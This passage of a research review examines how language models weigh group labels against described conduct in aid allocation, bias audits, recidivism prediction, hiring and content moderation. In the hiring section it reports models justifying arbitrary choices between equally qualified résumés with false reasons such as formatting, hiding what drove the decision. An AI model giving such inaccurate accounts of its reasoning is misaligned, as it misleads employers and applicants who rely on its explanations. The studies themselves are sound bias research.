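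The results for hip surgery weakly support this. Smoking makes recovery from the operation harder, and models chose the non-smoker 23% of the time, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer treatment. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

The form of the question could also explain it. A kidney can't be shared, and Hosseini and colleagues offered a random choice as one of three answers. Lukk's instructions for dividing the money included a sample answer with five unequal amounts, from $3,000 down to $1,000. That may have encouraged models to look for differences between the appeals. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could tell models that everyone will use the money equally well and offer a lottery as an option.

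### Should models share the human view of fault?

Aid comes from taxpayers or donors, so there is a case for following their sense of who deserves it. FairFund-Bench gives models a higher score for doing this, and the larger models tend to score higher. But Lukk treats the score as a measure of how closely models resemble people, not of justice, and worries about models that penalise stigmatised causes. The score also compares models only with general survey findings, because Lukk did not ask people to judge these appeals.

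A model has only the applicant's word, so if a statement about counselling is worth $590, the money goes to people who know to include one, whether or not it is true. People who admit to drinking and say no more get less, and may do worse than people who hide it. Human donors can make the same mistake, but they differ, so someone whom one donor refuses may persuade another. Applicants lose that second chance when an agency gives every application to the same model.

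The Dutch respondents penalised immigrants even when the other facts were favourable, so a model that copied human judgment would copy that penalty as well as the concern with fault. BRISPO's *new article on discrimination and deservingness* describes research in Belgium by De Coninck and colleagues, who argue that people can justify discrimination by treating fairness as something migrants must earn. Anyone who wants models to adopt the public's view of drinking but not its view of immigrants needs a reason other than public opinion, which would support adopting both.

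For public programmes, the published rules are a better standard than public opinion. If a housing office promises to rank households by vulnerability, a model that ranks them lower for being at fault is applying the wrong rule, even if many voters would agree with it. Models may not apply any recognisable rule. *Street-Level AI* compared models' rankings of homeless households with an official scoring system and with caseworkers' decisions, and concluded that the rankings fit neither the vulnerability scores nor any established principle for sharing out scarce goods.

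### One model, several verdicts on bias

Lukk built FairFund-Bench partly to find out why audits of the same models disagree. In an earlier audit, Nghiem and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred candidates with women's names when choosing from a group, but suggested lower salaries for women when considering candidates one at a time. FairFund-Bench produced similar contradictions even when the appeals and the 14 models were held constant.

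| Task | Result compared with white claimants |
|---|---|
| Rate one appeal (1 to 5) | Black +0.09, Hispanic +0.06, Asian +0.05 |
| Rank several appeals | Asian claimants 0.067 places lower, no significant difference for Black or Hispanic claimants |
| Divide money, appeals identical except for the name | Almost always equal shares |
| Divide money, appeals about different situations | Average gap of $121 |

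An auditor who used only one of these tasks could report that the models favour minorities, disfavour some of them, or treat everyone alike, depending on the task. All the differences are small. The $121 may partly reflect chance, because it averages the size of each model's gap regardless of which group came out ahead.

When only the name differed, the median model gave equal shares every time. Lukk suggests that models may recognise such a prompt as a test, or respond to its similarity to bias tests in their training data. They may also be correctly applying the principle that a name is no reason to give anyone more money. But that principle alone wouldn't explain why the gaps reappear when the situations differ. When only the cause of need differed, models almost never gave equal shares, even though those prompts look just as much like a test.

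Nobody has tested whether models treat a role noun like a name or like a cause. If they treat "refugee" like a name, an audit that changes only that word could find equal shares and miss an effect that would appear in a set of real applications.

Direct comparison can increase bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African-American Vernacular English (AAVE) and the other in Standard American English. The models generally rated the AAVE versions worse, and the gap was usually larger when the models were given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, it grew by about half on average.

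Naming the dialect reduced DeepSeek's bias when the model rated tweets separately but increased it when the model compared them, so a label's effect can depend on the task. Unlike a name, dialect also changes the text being rated. Some of the largest gaps were in judgments of how articulate the tweets were, which depend partly on wording.

A model's answers can also depend on how the prompt signals a group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They indicated the user's race or gender through a first name, a dialect (for race only), earlier conversations or an explicit description, and measured how each cue changed the answer to each prompt. The changes correlated at 0.98 between Black and white users signalled by the same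 kind of cue, but only at 0.66 between different cues for the same race. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them.

Those cues described the person asking for advice, not someone the model was judging, but they are still a reason not to generalise from the names in FairFund-Bench to an appeal that says "I am Black". Similarly, "refugee", "received asylum in March" and an account of fleeing a war might each affect a model differently, even if they describe the same woman.

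### Displaced people and veterans

Internally displaced people have had to leave their homes but remain in their own country, so they are usually fellow citizens of the people judging them. In *WarBias*, Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) compiled 120 stereotypes about displaced people and veterans from research in Ukraine and elsewhere. Many concern deservingness, such as the claim that displaced people constantly depend on assistance.

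The main test pairs a sentence that expresses a stereotype with one that counters it. It asks which sentence the group's name makes more probable, using the log-probability that the model assigns to each sentence:

δ = log p(sentence about the group) − log p(same sentence about "people")

Suppose "Displaced people damage rented housing" has a log-probability of −40 and "People damage rented housing" has −43 (these numbers are invented). The difference, δ, is 3, and if δ is only 2 for the sentence that counters the stereotype, the model prefers the stereotype. This comparison isolates the effect of the noun for the group unusually well, because each sentence differs from its control only in that noun. A model with no overall preference would choose the stereotype in 50% of pairs.

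In Ukrainian, four of the six models preferred stereotypes about at least one of the groups, most strongly about displaced people. The English results were mostly balanced, although people had not yet checked the machine-translated English sentences. Llama 3.1 8B's apparent bias about displaced people reversed with the language, as it preferred the stereotype in 36.1% of Ukrainian pairs and 68.6% of English ones.

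These scores measure the probability a model assigns to sentences, which may not predict how it would judge a person. Makovska and colleagues also wrote questions about pairs of people. In one, a displaced person and someone who had never been displaced have both moved out of rented flats, and the model must say who damaged the furniture. Some versions state who did it. If, contrary to the stereotype, it was the person who had never been displaced, a model that blamed the displaced person would be letting the label override the stated conduct. Other versions give no evidence, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information.

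The researchers also removed that answer from the versions without evidence, which forced the models to guess. The table compares these guesses with the results of the sentence test for displaced people, both in Ukrainian.

| Model | Preferred the stereotypical sentence | Made the stereotypical guess |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.9% | 41.9% |
| MamayLM 12B | 72.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.1% | 35.8% |
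| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.1% | 46.1% |

The three models that most preferred stereotypical sentences guessed against the stereotype more often than with it. Further training to remove the stereotypes lowered the preference for stereotypical sentences in 46 of 48 trials, often by a large amount, but changed the share of stereotypical guesses by less than six percentage points in every case. A model can therefore associate displaced people with damaged flats when it predicts text without choosing them when it has to name a culprit.

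## A criminal record against later conduct: risk prediction and hiring

A model that blames a displaced tenant for broken furniture may be relying only on a role label. A criminal record is harder to classify because it also describes conduct. "Convicted of theft in 2015" reports something the person did, and a court has checked it, while nobody has checked most of the good deeds in a file.

Forms often reduce a criminal record to a tick beside the question "Have you ever been convicted of a crime?" Like the noun "ex-convict", the tick leaves the reader to guess the offence, the date and everything the person has done since. Daniel's eight-month sentence for theft in 2015 and another man's conviction for armed robbery last year produce the same tick.

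Even a full record describes only past conduct, while an employer or a judge usually wants to know what the person will do next.

### How a record loses its value

People who have offended are more likely than others to offend in the future, but the difference shrinks the longer they go without offending. The criminologists Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway showed this in 2006 with data on people born in Philadelphia. After six or seven years without an offence, the risk for someone with a record was only slightly higher than for someone without one.

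Bayes' rule helps explain this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people leaving prison are persistent offenders, who have a 30% chance of arrest each year. The other half have given up crime and have a 3% chance, the same as people without records. Each year without an arrest then multiplies the odds that someone is a persistent offender by the ratio of the two groups' chances of avoiding arrest, which is 0.70 / 0.97, or about 0.72.

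| Years without arrest | Chance of being a persistent offender | Chance of arrest in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 27% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 16% | 7.4% |
| 7 | 9% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 4% | 4.0% |

Nobody in this example reforms after leaving prison. The risk falls only because the persistent offenders gradually reveal themselves by reoffending. Real people also tend to commit fewer crimes as they get older, which would make the risk fall faster.

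A year without reoffending, like returning a lost wallet, is weak evidence by itself, but such evidence adds up. A ticked criminal-record box on a job application shows none of this later conduct, so an employer who sees only the tick can't tell a 16.5% risk from a 4% risk.

Arrest figures, like other official crime rates, depend on who gets caught, and the police may watch people with records more closely than others.

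### Predicting reoffending from a short description

Some American courts use statistical tools to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The best known, COMPAS, scores each person's risk from 1 to 10. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) compares COMPAS with three language models and with ordinary people, using 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida.

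Three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo, answered yes or no to whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. They based each answer on a few sentences that gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge, and number of earlier convictions and juvenile charges. In an earlier study, 20 people had answered the same question about each defendant, and the researchers used the majority vote.

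About 48% of the defendants reoffended, as measured by arrests. All three models predicted reoffending more often than that, while COMPAS and the human majority predicted it at close to the actual rate. The models were no more accurate than the human majority, and the best model nearly matched COMPAS only when the description included the defendant's race. The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models, because a majority vote among 20 people is usually more accurate than one person's guess.

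A model's threshold for answering yes seems to depend heavily on prompt details unrelated to the defendant. Adding a photo changed the models' predictions, apparently regardless of what it showed, and an instruction to ignore protected characteristics could sharply reduce the number of yes answers. The excess of yes answers may therefore not reflect a stable assessment of people with records.

In *AgenticSimLaw*, Chun, Elkins and Lee (2026) gave models much more information. Their 1,412 cases came from a national survey of young Americans that covered education, jobs, family, drug use and religion as well as criminal history. In about 28% of the cases, the person was arrested again within three years, so a program that always answered no would be right about 72% of the time.

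| Predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always answering no | 72% |
| Random forest (a statistical method) | 76% |
| Dolphin 3, a small open model | 77% |
| o3-mini, without examples | 49% |
| o3-mini, with 30 examples | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without examples | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 30 examples | 57% |

Dolphin's 77% accuracy isn't reliably better than always answering no, because it comes from 150 cases and has a margin of error of about seven points. Claude's accuracy was 43%, so it was wrong in 57% of cases. Only 28% of cases involved another arrest, so in at least 29% of all cases Claude predicted an arrest that didn't happen. The examples reduced the errors, perhaps by showing the models how rare another arrest was. But the F1 scores that Chun and colleagues report for these two models don't fit the accuracies at a base rate of 28%, so the accuracies also need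 some caution.

In another test, a model played the prosecutor, the defence and the judge in a simulated trial of seven turns. The defence had to argue from protective facts, such as a supportive family, which a model might otherwise neglect. The best accuracy was 76%, no higher than without the trial.

These models are all old or small, and newer ones may do better. Human judges also set a fairly low standard for comparison. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges released defendants with a 75% risk of crime at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than the riskiest in particular. Some of this may be deliberate, since judges can release someone for reasons that have little to do with risk.

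### A score that followed the record

None of these results shows which facts the models relied on. The best evidence on that comes from *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026), which tests whether a model's predictions can make the results of experiments more precise. One of its tests used 1,003 people whom police in Washington, DC had arrested on drug charges in 2002 and 2003. Courts had assigned the cases to judges at random, so researchers could study the effects of different sentences. The outcome was whether the person was arrested again within four years.

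When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini about one defendant at a time, it predicted that none would reoffend. So they showed it two defendants at once and asked which was more likely to reoffend. They presented each pair in both orders because the model slightly favoured whichever person came first. A defendant's risk score was the share of comparisons in which the model picked that person.

The table shows how closely the score was correlated with some of the facts in the prompt and with what happened later.

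| | Correlation with the model's risk score |
|---|---|
| Earlier felony conviction | 0.91 |
| Any earlier conviction | 0.81 |
| Any earlier arrest | 0.64 |
| Age | 0.28 |
| Current charge of distributing drugs | 0.05 |
| New arrest within four years | −0.02 |

A correlation of 0.91 means that whether the person had a felony conviction accounts for about 84% of the variation in the scores. It implies that the model picked defendants with a felony conviction in roughly 73% of their comparisons, and those without one in roughly 23%. The current charge, the most recent conduct in the prompt, hardly mattered. Of the nine facts about it, only heroin had a correlation above 0.1 in either direction (0.26).

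But the score didn't predict new arrests. Criminal history as a whole didn't predict them in this sample either, and the best predictor, age, was weak. The researchers requested a short explanation with some of the answers, and these explanations confirmed that the model was relying mainly on past arrests and convictions.

The model's reliance on the criminal record had some basis. As Lowe and colleagues point out, most research finds that earlier offending predicts later offending, especially soon after an offence. Someone who knew nothing about this sample would probably have relied on the record too. The model applied a generally true rule to a group in which it happened to fail, much as a reader does with a stereotype.

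The design also made it harder for the language model to do well. The researchers compared defendants only within groups of about 100 whose risks were similar according to a statistical model. If a record had raised the risk, this grouping would already have removed part of the difference. The grouping may also explain why the language model gave slightly higher scores to older defendants, although older people in the sample were less likely to be arrested again. An older man may have been in the same group as a younger one only because something else, such as a longer record, raised his estimated risk.

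The prompt stated whether a defendant had a felony conviction, but it left out the details a reader needs to discount a record: when the conviction happened, how many there were, and any good conduct since. A single conviction from 1985 looked the same as three from 2001. The experiment therefore shows that a record can dominate a model's judgment when it appears almost as a label, but not whether the model would have given less weight to an old conviction if the prompt had included the date.

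### Using conduct after the conviction

A person's later conduct can help predict reoffending even when their earlier record does not. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) studied a low-security correctional facility where the available facts from before people's arrival predicted little about reoffending. Measures that AI extracted from written exchanges inside the facility predicted it much better. The AI turned the text into numbers for a statistical analysis, and a model that reads the same messages and gives its own opinion might use them badly.

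Designers can also require that progress in rehabilitation always lower a person's risk score. Singh and Castillo (2026) did this in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, where they built new models for a prison risk tool that has been in use for over 15 years. The new models still predicted reoffending better than the earlier ones.

Such a guarantee is much easier to give for a statistical model, because its designer can restrict the direction in which each fact moves the score. A language model has no such setting, so someone would have to test many files with and without a fact such as "completed a training course" and check that adding it never raises the score.

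Singh and Castillo also suggest using the lowest score when several equally accurate models disagree about the same inmate. This seems fair to the inmate, since the disagreement suggests that the evidence is inconclusive.

### Facts that a court may consider

The law often requires criminal courts to consider a defendant's record. Chinese law, for example, prescribes a heavier sentence for many people who commit another serious offence within five years of finishing a prison term. An audit of sentencing therefore has to separate facts that may lawfully change a sentence from labels that may not.

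In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) used 1,100 Chinese court documents to test whether 65 labels that should make no difference to a sentence affected the ones models gave. The labels included the defendant's occupation, wealth, religion and household registration, as well as facts about the judge and the court. The researchers changed one label at a time and kept the crime the same, so a defendant might have no savings in one version of a case and a million yuan in another. Sixteen models had to set a sentence in months.

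The researchers left out cases in which a label would be legally relevant. For example, they didn't vary occupation in bribery cases, because holding public office can be part of the crime. Defining a label by its legal relevance is better than defining it by its grammar, since the same word can be irrelevant to a theft charge but essential to a corruption charge. The 65 labels don't include a criminal record.

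With the models set to give the least random answers, changing a label changed the criminal sentence they gave in more than 15% of documents on average. Some of these changes were probably noise, because even at this setting a model can answer the same prompt differently. The researchers therefore tested whether each of 96 label values shifted sentences in a consistent direction in each model. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about five values per model would be significant by chance alone. Fourteen of the 15 models tested at this setting had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain. The defendant's wealth was significant in 10 of 13 models, but the victim's age was significant in only one.

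The models' biases were often in the same direction as those found earlier in human judges. When sex or household registration affected the sentence, women generally got shorter terms and defendants registered in rural areas tended to get longer ones. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones also showed more bias, which suggests they had learned their accuracy and their bias from the same source.

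The number of statistically significant labels doesn't show how large their effects were, and with around 1,000 documents per label, even a small shift could be significant. The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, an error that could matter more to a defendant than the effect of any label.

### What a record costs a job applicant

The best-known evidence on criminal records and hiring is a field experiment that the sociologist Devah Pager published in 2003 as *The Mark of a Criminal Record*. She sent two pairs of young men, one white and one Black, to apply for 350 entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. The men in each pair had similar qualifications, but one reported a felony drug conviction and 18 months in prison. They took turns reporting the record, so a difference in charm or appearance couldn't explain the results. The table shows how often employers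 called them back.

| | No record | Criminal record |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 34% | 17% |
| Black applicants | 14% | 5% |

A criminal record halved the white applicants' chances of a callback and cut the Black applicants' chances by nearly two thirds. Employers were also slightly more likely to call back a white man with a record than a Black man without one.

Pager measured the effect of the whole record, including the conviction, the prison term and whatever image employers had of an ex-convict. She didn't vary how the record was worded or give some of the men better conduct after prison, so her results don't show how employers would have weighed a record against later conduct.

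A 2022 survey experiment varied both the man's later conduct and the label used for him. Researchers showed a job application from a Black man with a felony conviction for aggravated assault to 2,775 Americans with hiring experience. The application listed a job training course he had taken voluntarily, one he had been required to take, or no course. Depending on the version, the text called him an "applicant", a "person" or a "person with a felony conviction". Participants rated how trustworthy, reliable and morally good he seemed and how likely he was to offend, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score.

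The voluntary course raised this score by 0.36 and the compulsory one by 0.17. The difference makes sense, because choosing to take a course is better evidence of motivation than obeying an order. "Person with a felony conviction" lowered the score by about as much as the compulsory course raised it, roughly half the effect of the voluntary course. "Applicant" and "person" differed little in their effects.

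The effect of the wording is close to a pure residual label effect, because every participant already knew about the conviction and repeating it added no facts. Person-first wording did worse here than wording that didn't mention the record, which is awkward for its advocates. But none of the versions called him a "felon", so the experiment doesn't contradict the evidence that person-first wording is better than a noun. The most practical lesson may be that a writer who has stated the conviction once should call him "the applicant" from then on.

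The wording also appeared in the questions. Participants rated whether "this person with a felony conviction" was likely to commit a crime, which is more leading than asking about "this applicant". Some of the effect may therefore come from the questions rather than from a lasting change in how participants saw the man.

Participants who had seen a training course among his credentials were also more likely to call him a "person" when explaining their decisions. The wording they had read had little consistent effect on this choice. Good conduct may therefore change which label people use, as well as how much weight they give it.

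### Whether models can recognise the better applicant

Audits that give a language model the same résumé with and without a conviction are hard to find. Large hiring audits have focused on demographics. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, ran 24,024 paired tests on each of 14 models, varying the applicant's race. It found that racial bias had reversed direction between older and newer models, so a result about criminal records might become outdated just as quickly.

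Later conduct can offset a record only if the model can at least detect that one applicant has something useful that another lacks. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability. The researchers collected 186 job advertisements and used models to write a résumé for each that met exactly the stated requirements. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, so the better applicant in every pair had all the other's qualifications and at least one more.

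Nine models picked one applicant from each pair as the better one or declined to choose. The table shows how often some of them chose correctly. The ranges reflect a difference between résumés written by Claude and those written by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
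| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

Most errors were refusals to choose, and for the typical model only 7% involved picking the worse applicant. Refusing is fairly harmless if a person then looks at both résumés, but many screening systems have to produce a ranking. The share of correct choices fell by an average of nine percentage points on real résumés from an online forum.

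A training course after prison might take up one line of a résumé, so the first column is probably the best guide to whether a model would detect it. The better models usually would. Deciding how much a conviction matters is harder. An employer has to do that when comparing Daniel with a less qualified man who has no record, but in these pairs one applicant was better in every way that differed.

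When two applicants were equally qualified, the correct response was to choose neither, but most models chose one in more than 10% of pairs that included demographic information. They sometimes justified the choice with a false claim, such as that one résumé had better formatting. A model that marked Daniel down for his record could likewise cite his formatting, and an employer who read only the explanation might never learn that his record was the reason.

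The same method could measure the weight of a criminal record. An experimenter could add a conviction to one of two equal résumés, then give that applicant extra qualifications until the model chose the two applicants equally often. If it took three qualifications to offset a theft from last year and three to offset one from 2015, the date would not be affecting the model's choices. The experimenter could then add the label "a thief" to the conviction and count how many more qualifications it took to offset the label.

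### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act bans the use of AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that help a human assess whether a person was involved in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. According to the preamble, people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour", and not on characteristics such as nationality, place of residence, debts or type of car alone.

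This is close to the distinction between labels and conduct, but a criminal record doesn't fit neatly into either category. A conviction is a verifiable fact about behaviour, but the exception concerns whether someone took part in a particular crime, and an old theft is weak evidence of that. If a tool uses a record to predict future crime, much depends on how the word "solely" is interpreted.

The Act classifies police tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk if they don't rely solely on profiling. Systems that filter job applications are also high-risk. Providers of both will have to manage risks, check data quality and allow for human oversight, but these duties now start only in December 2027. The ban doesn't specify how much less an old conviction should count than a recent one.

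American guidance was more specific. In 2012, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, issued guidance on criminal records. Taft's *EEOC Updates Policy Regarding Employer Use of Background Checks* explains that employers could not use a record to screen people out unless the conviction was related to the job. The guidance asked employers to consider how serious the offence was, how much time had passed and what the job involved, none of which they can learn from a tick on a form.

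The EEOC has rescinded that guidance by a vote it announced in late October 2026. The law against discrimination remains, and the three questions come from a 1970s court case, so judges can still ask them. Before the vote, lawyers quoted in Law360's *3 Things To Know If EEOC Ditches Criminal History Guidance* warned that employers who ask about criminal histories would still face legal risks. The agency was also close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Those guidelines matter for criminal records because a rule against hiring anyone with a conviction can exclude some racial groups more than others, even if nobody intends it to.

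State and local laws also still apply, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026). New York's law is unusually explicit about later conduct. It requires many employers to consider the time since the offence, the person's age when it happened, and any evidence of rehabilitation and good conduct. An employer there could hardly meet this requirement with a screening model that receives only a yes-or-no answer about whether the applicant has a criminal record.

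## Content moderation: group names against what a text does

Content moderators decide which posts a website should hide, label or delete, and they can't tell what a writer is doing from the name of a group alone. The word "Muslim" may appear in an insult, a news report, a reply to an insult or a writer's description of himself, and normally only the insult breaks the rules. But people who insult Muslims usually name them, so moderators may be tempted to treat the word itself as a sign of an insult. Here the group name corresponds to the role label, and what the writer is doing corresponds to the described conduct.

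The parallel isn't exact. Platforms often define hate speech as an attack on a group their rules protect, so a moderator does need to know which group a text is about. The group's name helps identify the target, but it doesn't show that the text attacks the group.

### A request for advice and a call for exclusion

Suppose a moderation model scores each post from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to be an attack, and the site removes any post that scores above 50.

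| | Asks for advice | Calls for exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| With the noun | "I am a recovering addict and I need advice" (60) | "Addicts should not live in this building" (90) |
| Without the noun | "I stopped taking heroin in March and I need advice" (10) | "Nobody who has been through rehab should live in this building" (30) |

The label raises the score by 50 in the first column and 60 in the second, an average of 55. Calling for exclusion raises it by 30 and 20, an average of 25. The label therefore affects the score more than the act does, and the site removes a request for help that uses the label while leaving up a call, without the label, to keep people out of their homes.

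### How a group name becomes a warning sign

The best-known early case is a classifier that gave "I am a gay man" a high score for toxicity. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the 127,820 Wikipedia discussion comments that had trained it. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was about

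0.096 × 3 / 0.5 = 0.58

The same calculation for "black" gives 11%, barely above average. So "gay" was evidence of toxicity for a reader who saw only that word. But the classifier had the whole sentence, and "I am a gay man" is not an attack on anyone. "Addict" could become evidence of toxicity in the same way if most people who used it in the training text were insulting someone.

To test this explanation, the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance how such terms were used. The differences in false alarms between terms fell by 29%, and the classifier did about as well as before on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The terms tested covered sexuality, gender, race, religion, nationality, age and disability, but not role labels such as "felon".

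### Five commercial services

Many websites buy moderation from large companies. They send posts to a service that returns scores, and they choose the score at which to act. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five such services with over five million queries between March and August 2024.

The researchers began with texts that people had already classified as hateful or harmless. The texts came from four collections, and the table shows two of them. ToxiGen is largely machine-written, and most of its attacks are coded. HateXplain contains short, explicit posts.

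| Service | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| Google | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective (from Google's Jigsaw unit) | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

OpenAI's 33% miss rate on the hateful texts in ToxiGen doesn't fit its reported accuracy of 70%, which would imply that it missed about 54%. Either way, every service missed at least a third of these texts. One sentence in ToxiGen ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without using a slur or naming any group.

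The moderation services tended to flag too many harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The services more often missed hateful texts about disabled, Asian and Latino people.

The texts about each group also differed in other ways, so these rates don't show that the names caused the errors. The researchers therefore swapped the names and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Most minority names raised the score compared with the name of the dominant group. "Gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but names for Latino people often lowered it slightly. The differences were mostly larger in harmless sentences, probably because hateful ones already scored near the maximum.

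Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Depending on the service, 9–35% of the false alarms were plain descriptions, 6–27% were neutral sentences in which the group name alone seemed to trigger the flag, and 6–9% were counter-speech (replies that challenge hate). Coded hate made up 19–28% of the misses, and positive words such as "lucky" and "brave" also contributed. But in 11–30% of cases, the two researchers were unsure or thought the service had been right, so the error rates in the table are probably somewhat too high.

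At least one of the services still had this problem in 2026. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested Perspective on machine-written text. Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, so only 15% of these flags were right. The wrongly flagged texts included one saying that gay people are awesome.

### Language models that flag too much or too little

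Jigsaw is retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to language models, which can apply a written policy. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested 13 models on about 1,400 items from seven collections, including 200 statements about groups from ToxiGen. The table gives results for those 200 statements.

| Model | Harmless statements flagged | Harmful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 1% |
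| Mistral 7B | 61% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 72% |

Llama and Mistral flagged a harmless statement in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo did not flag "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur, but Gemma and Mistral did.

Although this resembles the invented example of the addict and the building, Llama may have flagged the story about coming out because it flagged nearly everything, not because the writer was gay. Llama also flagged every harmless item in a collection of everyday moral judgments, which isn't about groups. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama's false alarms in that collection fell from 100% to 42%, and OLMo's rose from 3% to 73%.

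These are small, older models. GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu included for reference, flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 19% of harmful ones across all seven collections.

### The same sentence about seven groups

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) provides a much better test of group names. It uses a crossed design that puts the names of seven groups into each of 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a standard set of test sentences. The groups are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of the templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not.

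Four recent models, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, classified the sentences. Harmless sentences produced few differences between groups. GLM appeared to flag far more harmless sentences about Black people (10.4%, against at most 3.6% for any other group), but 8 of its 13 false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark includes only for some groups. With identical sentences, the gap was 3.6 percentage points. The older tendency to flag a sentence because it names a group had largely disappeared in these models.

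The larger differences were in missed hate speech. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. In its explanations, Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed an attack on women. The pattern resembles an interpretive effect, though the explanations are only weak evidence of one.

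Whether a sentence was hateful still affected flagging far more than which group it named. Hy4's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was 0.959 across the whole benchmark, so it was about 92 percentage points more likely to flag a hateful sentence than a harmless one (2 × 0.959 − 1 = 0.918). That difference is roughly eleven times the gap for women. But most of these sentences are blunt, and a group's name might matter more in a coded or ambiguous one.

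"Immigrants" is the only name in the test that resembles a role label based on legal status. Hy4 missed attacks on immigrants 2.9 points more often than the same attacks on other groups, sometimes classifying them as political opinion. When the researchers added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, the gap grew to 6.7 points. The definition covers national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's responses cited that omission as the reason. The definition does mention sex, but adding it didn't significantly reduce the gap for women. If a platform's list of protected characteristics omits addiction and criminal records, its model might likewise let through attacks on addicts and felons, which could be the correct decision under the platform's rules.

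None of these studies tested "addict", "felon" or "refugee", so the evidence on moderation is almost entirely about demographic groups. The closest evidence on health conditions comes from *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), which tested how well models detect stigma. The models found stigma in a negative clinical description of borderline personality disorder that human annotators had judged free of it, and they often missed the shame and guilt in a hopeful post about recovering from alcoholism. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common either mistake is.

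### Slurs that depend on the speaker

A moderator sometimes needs to know whether a writer belongs to the group that a slur targets. Members of the group may use the slur for themselves with pride or affection, while an outsider who writes the same words may be attacking them.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the targeted community had judged each post. The researchers measured agreement with the majority using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Across the three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the slur against Black people, where nearly every score was negative.

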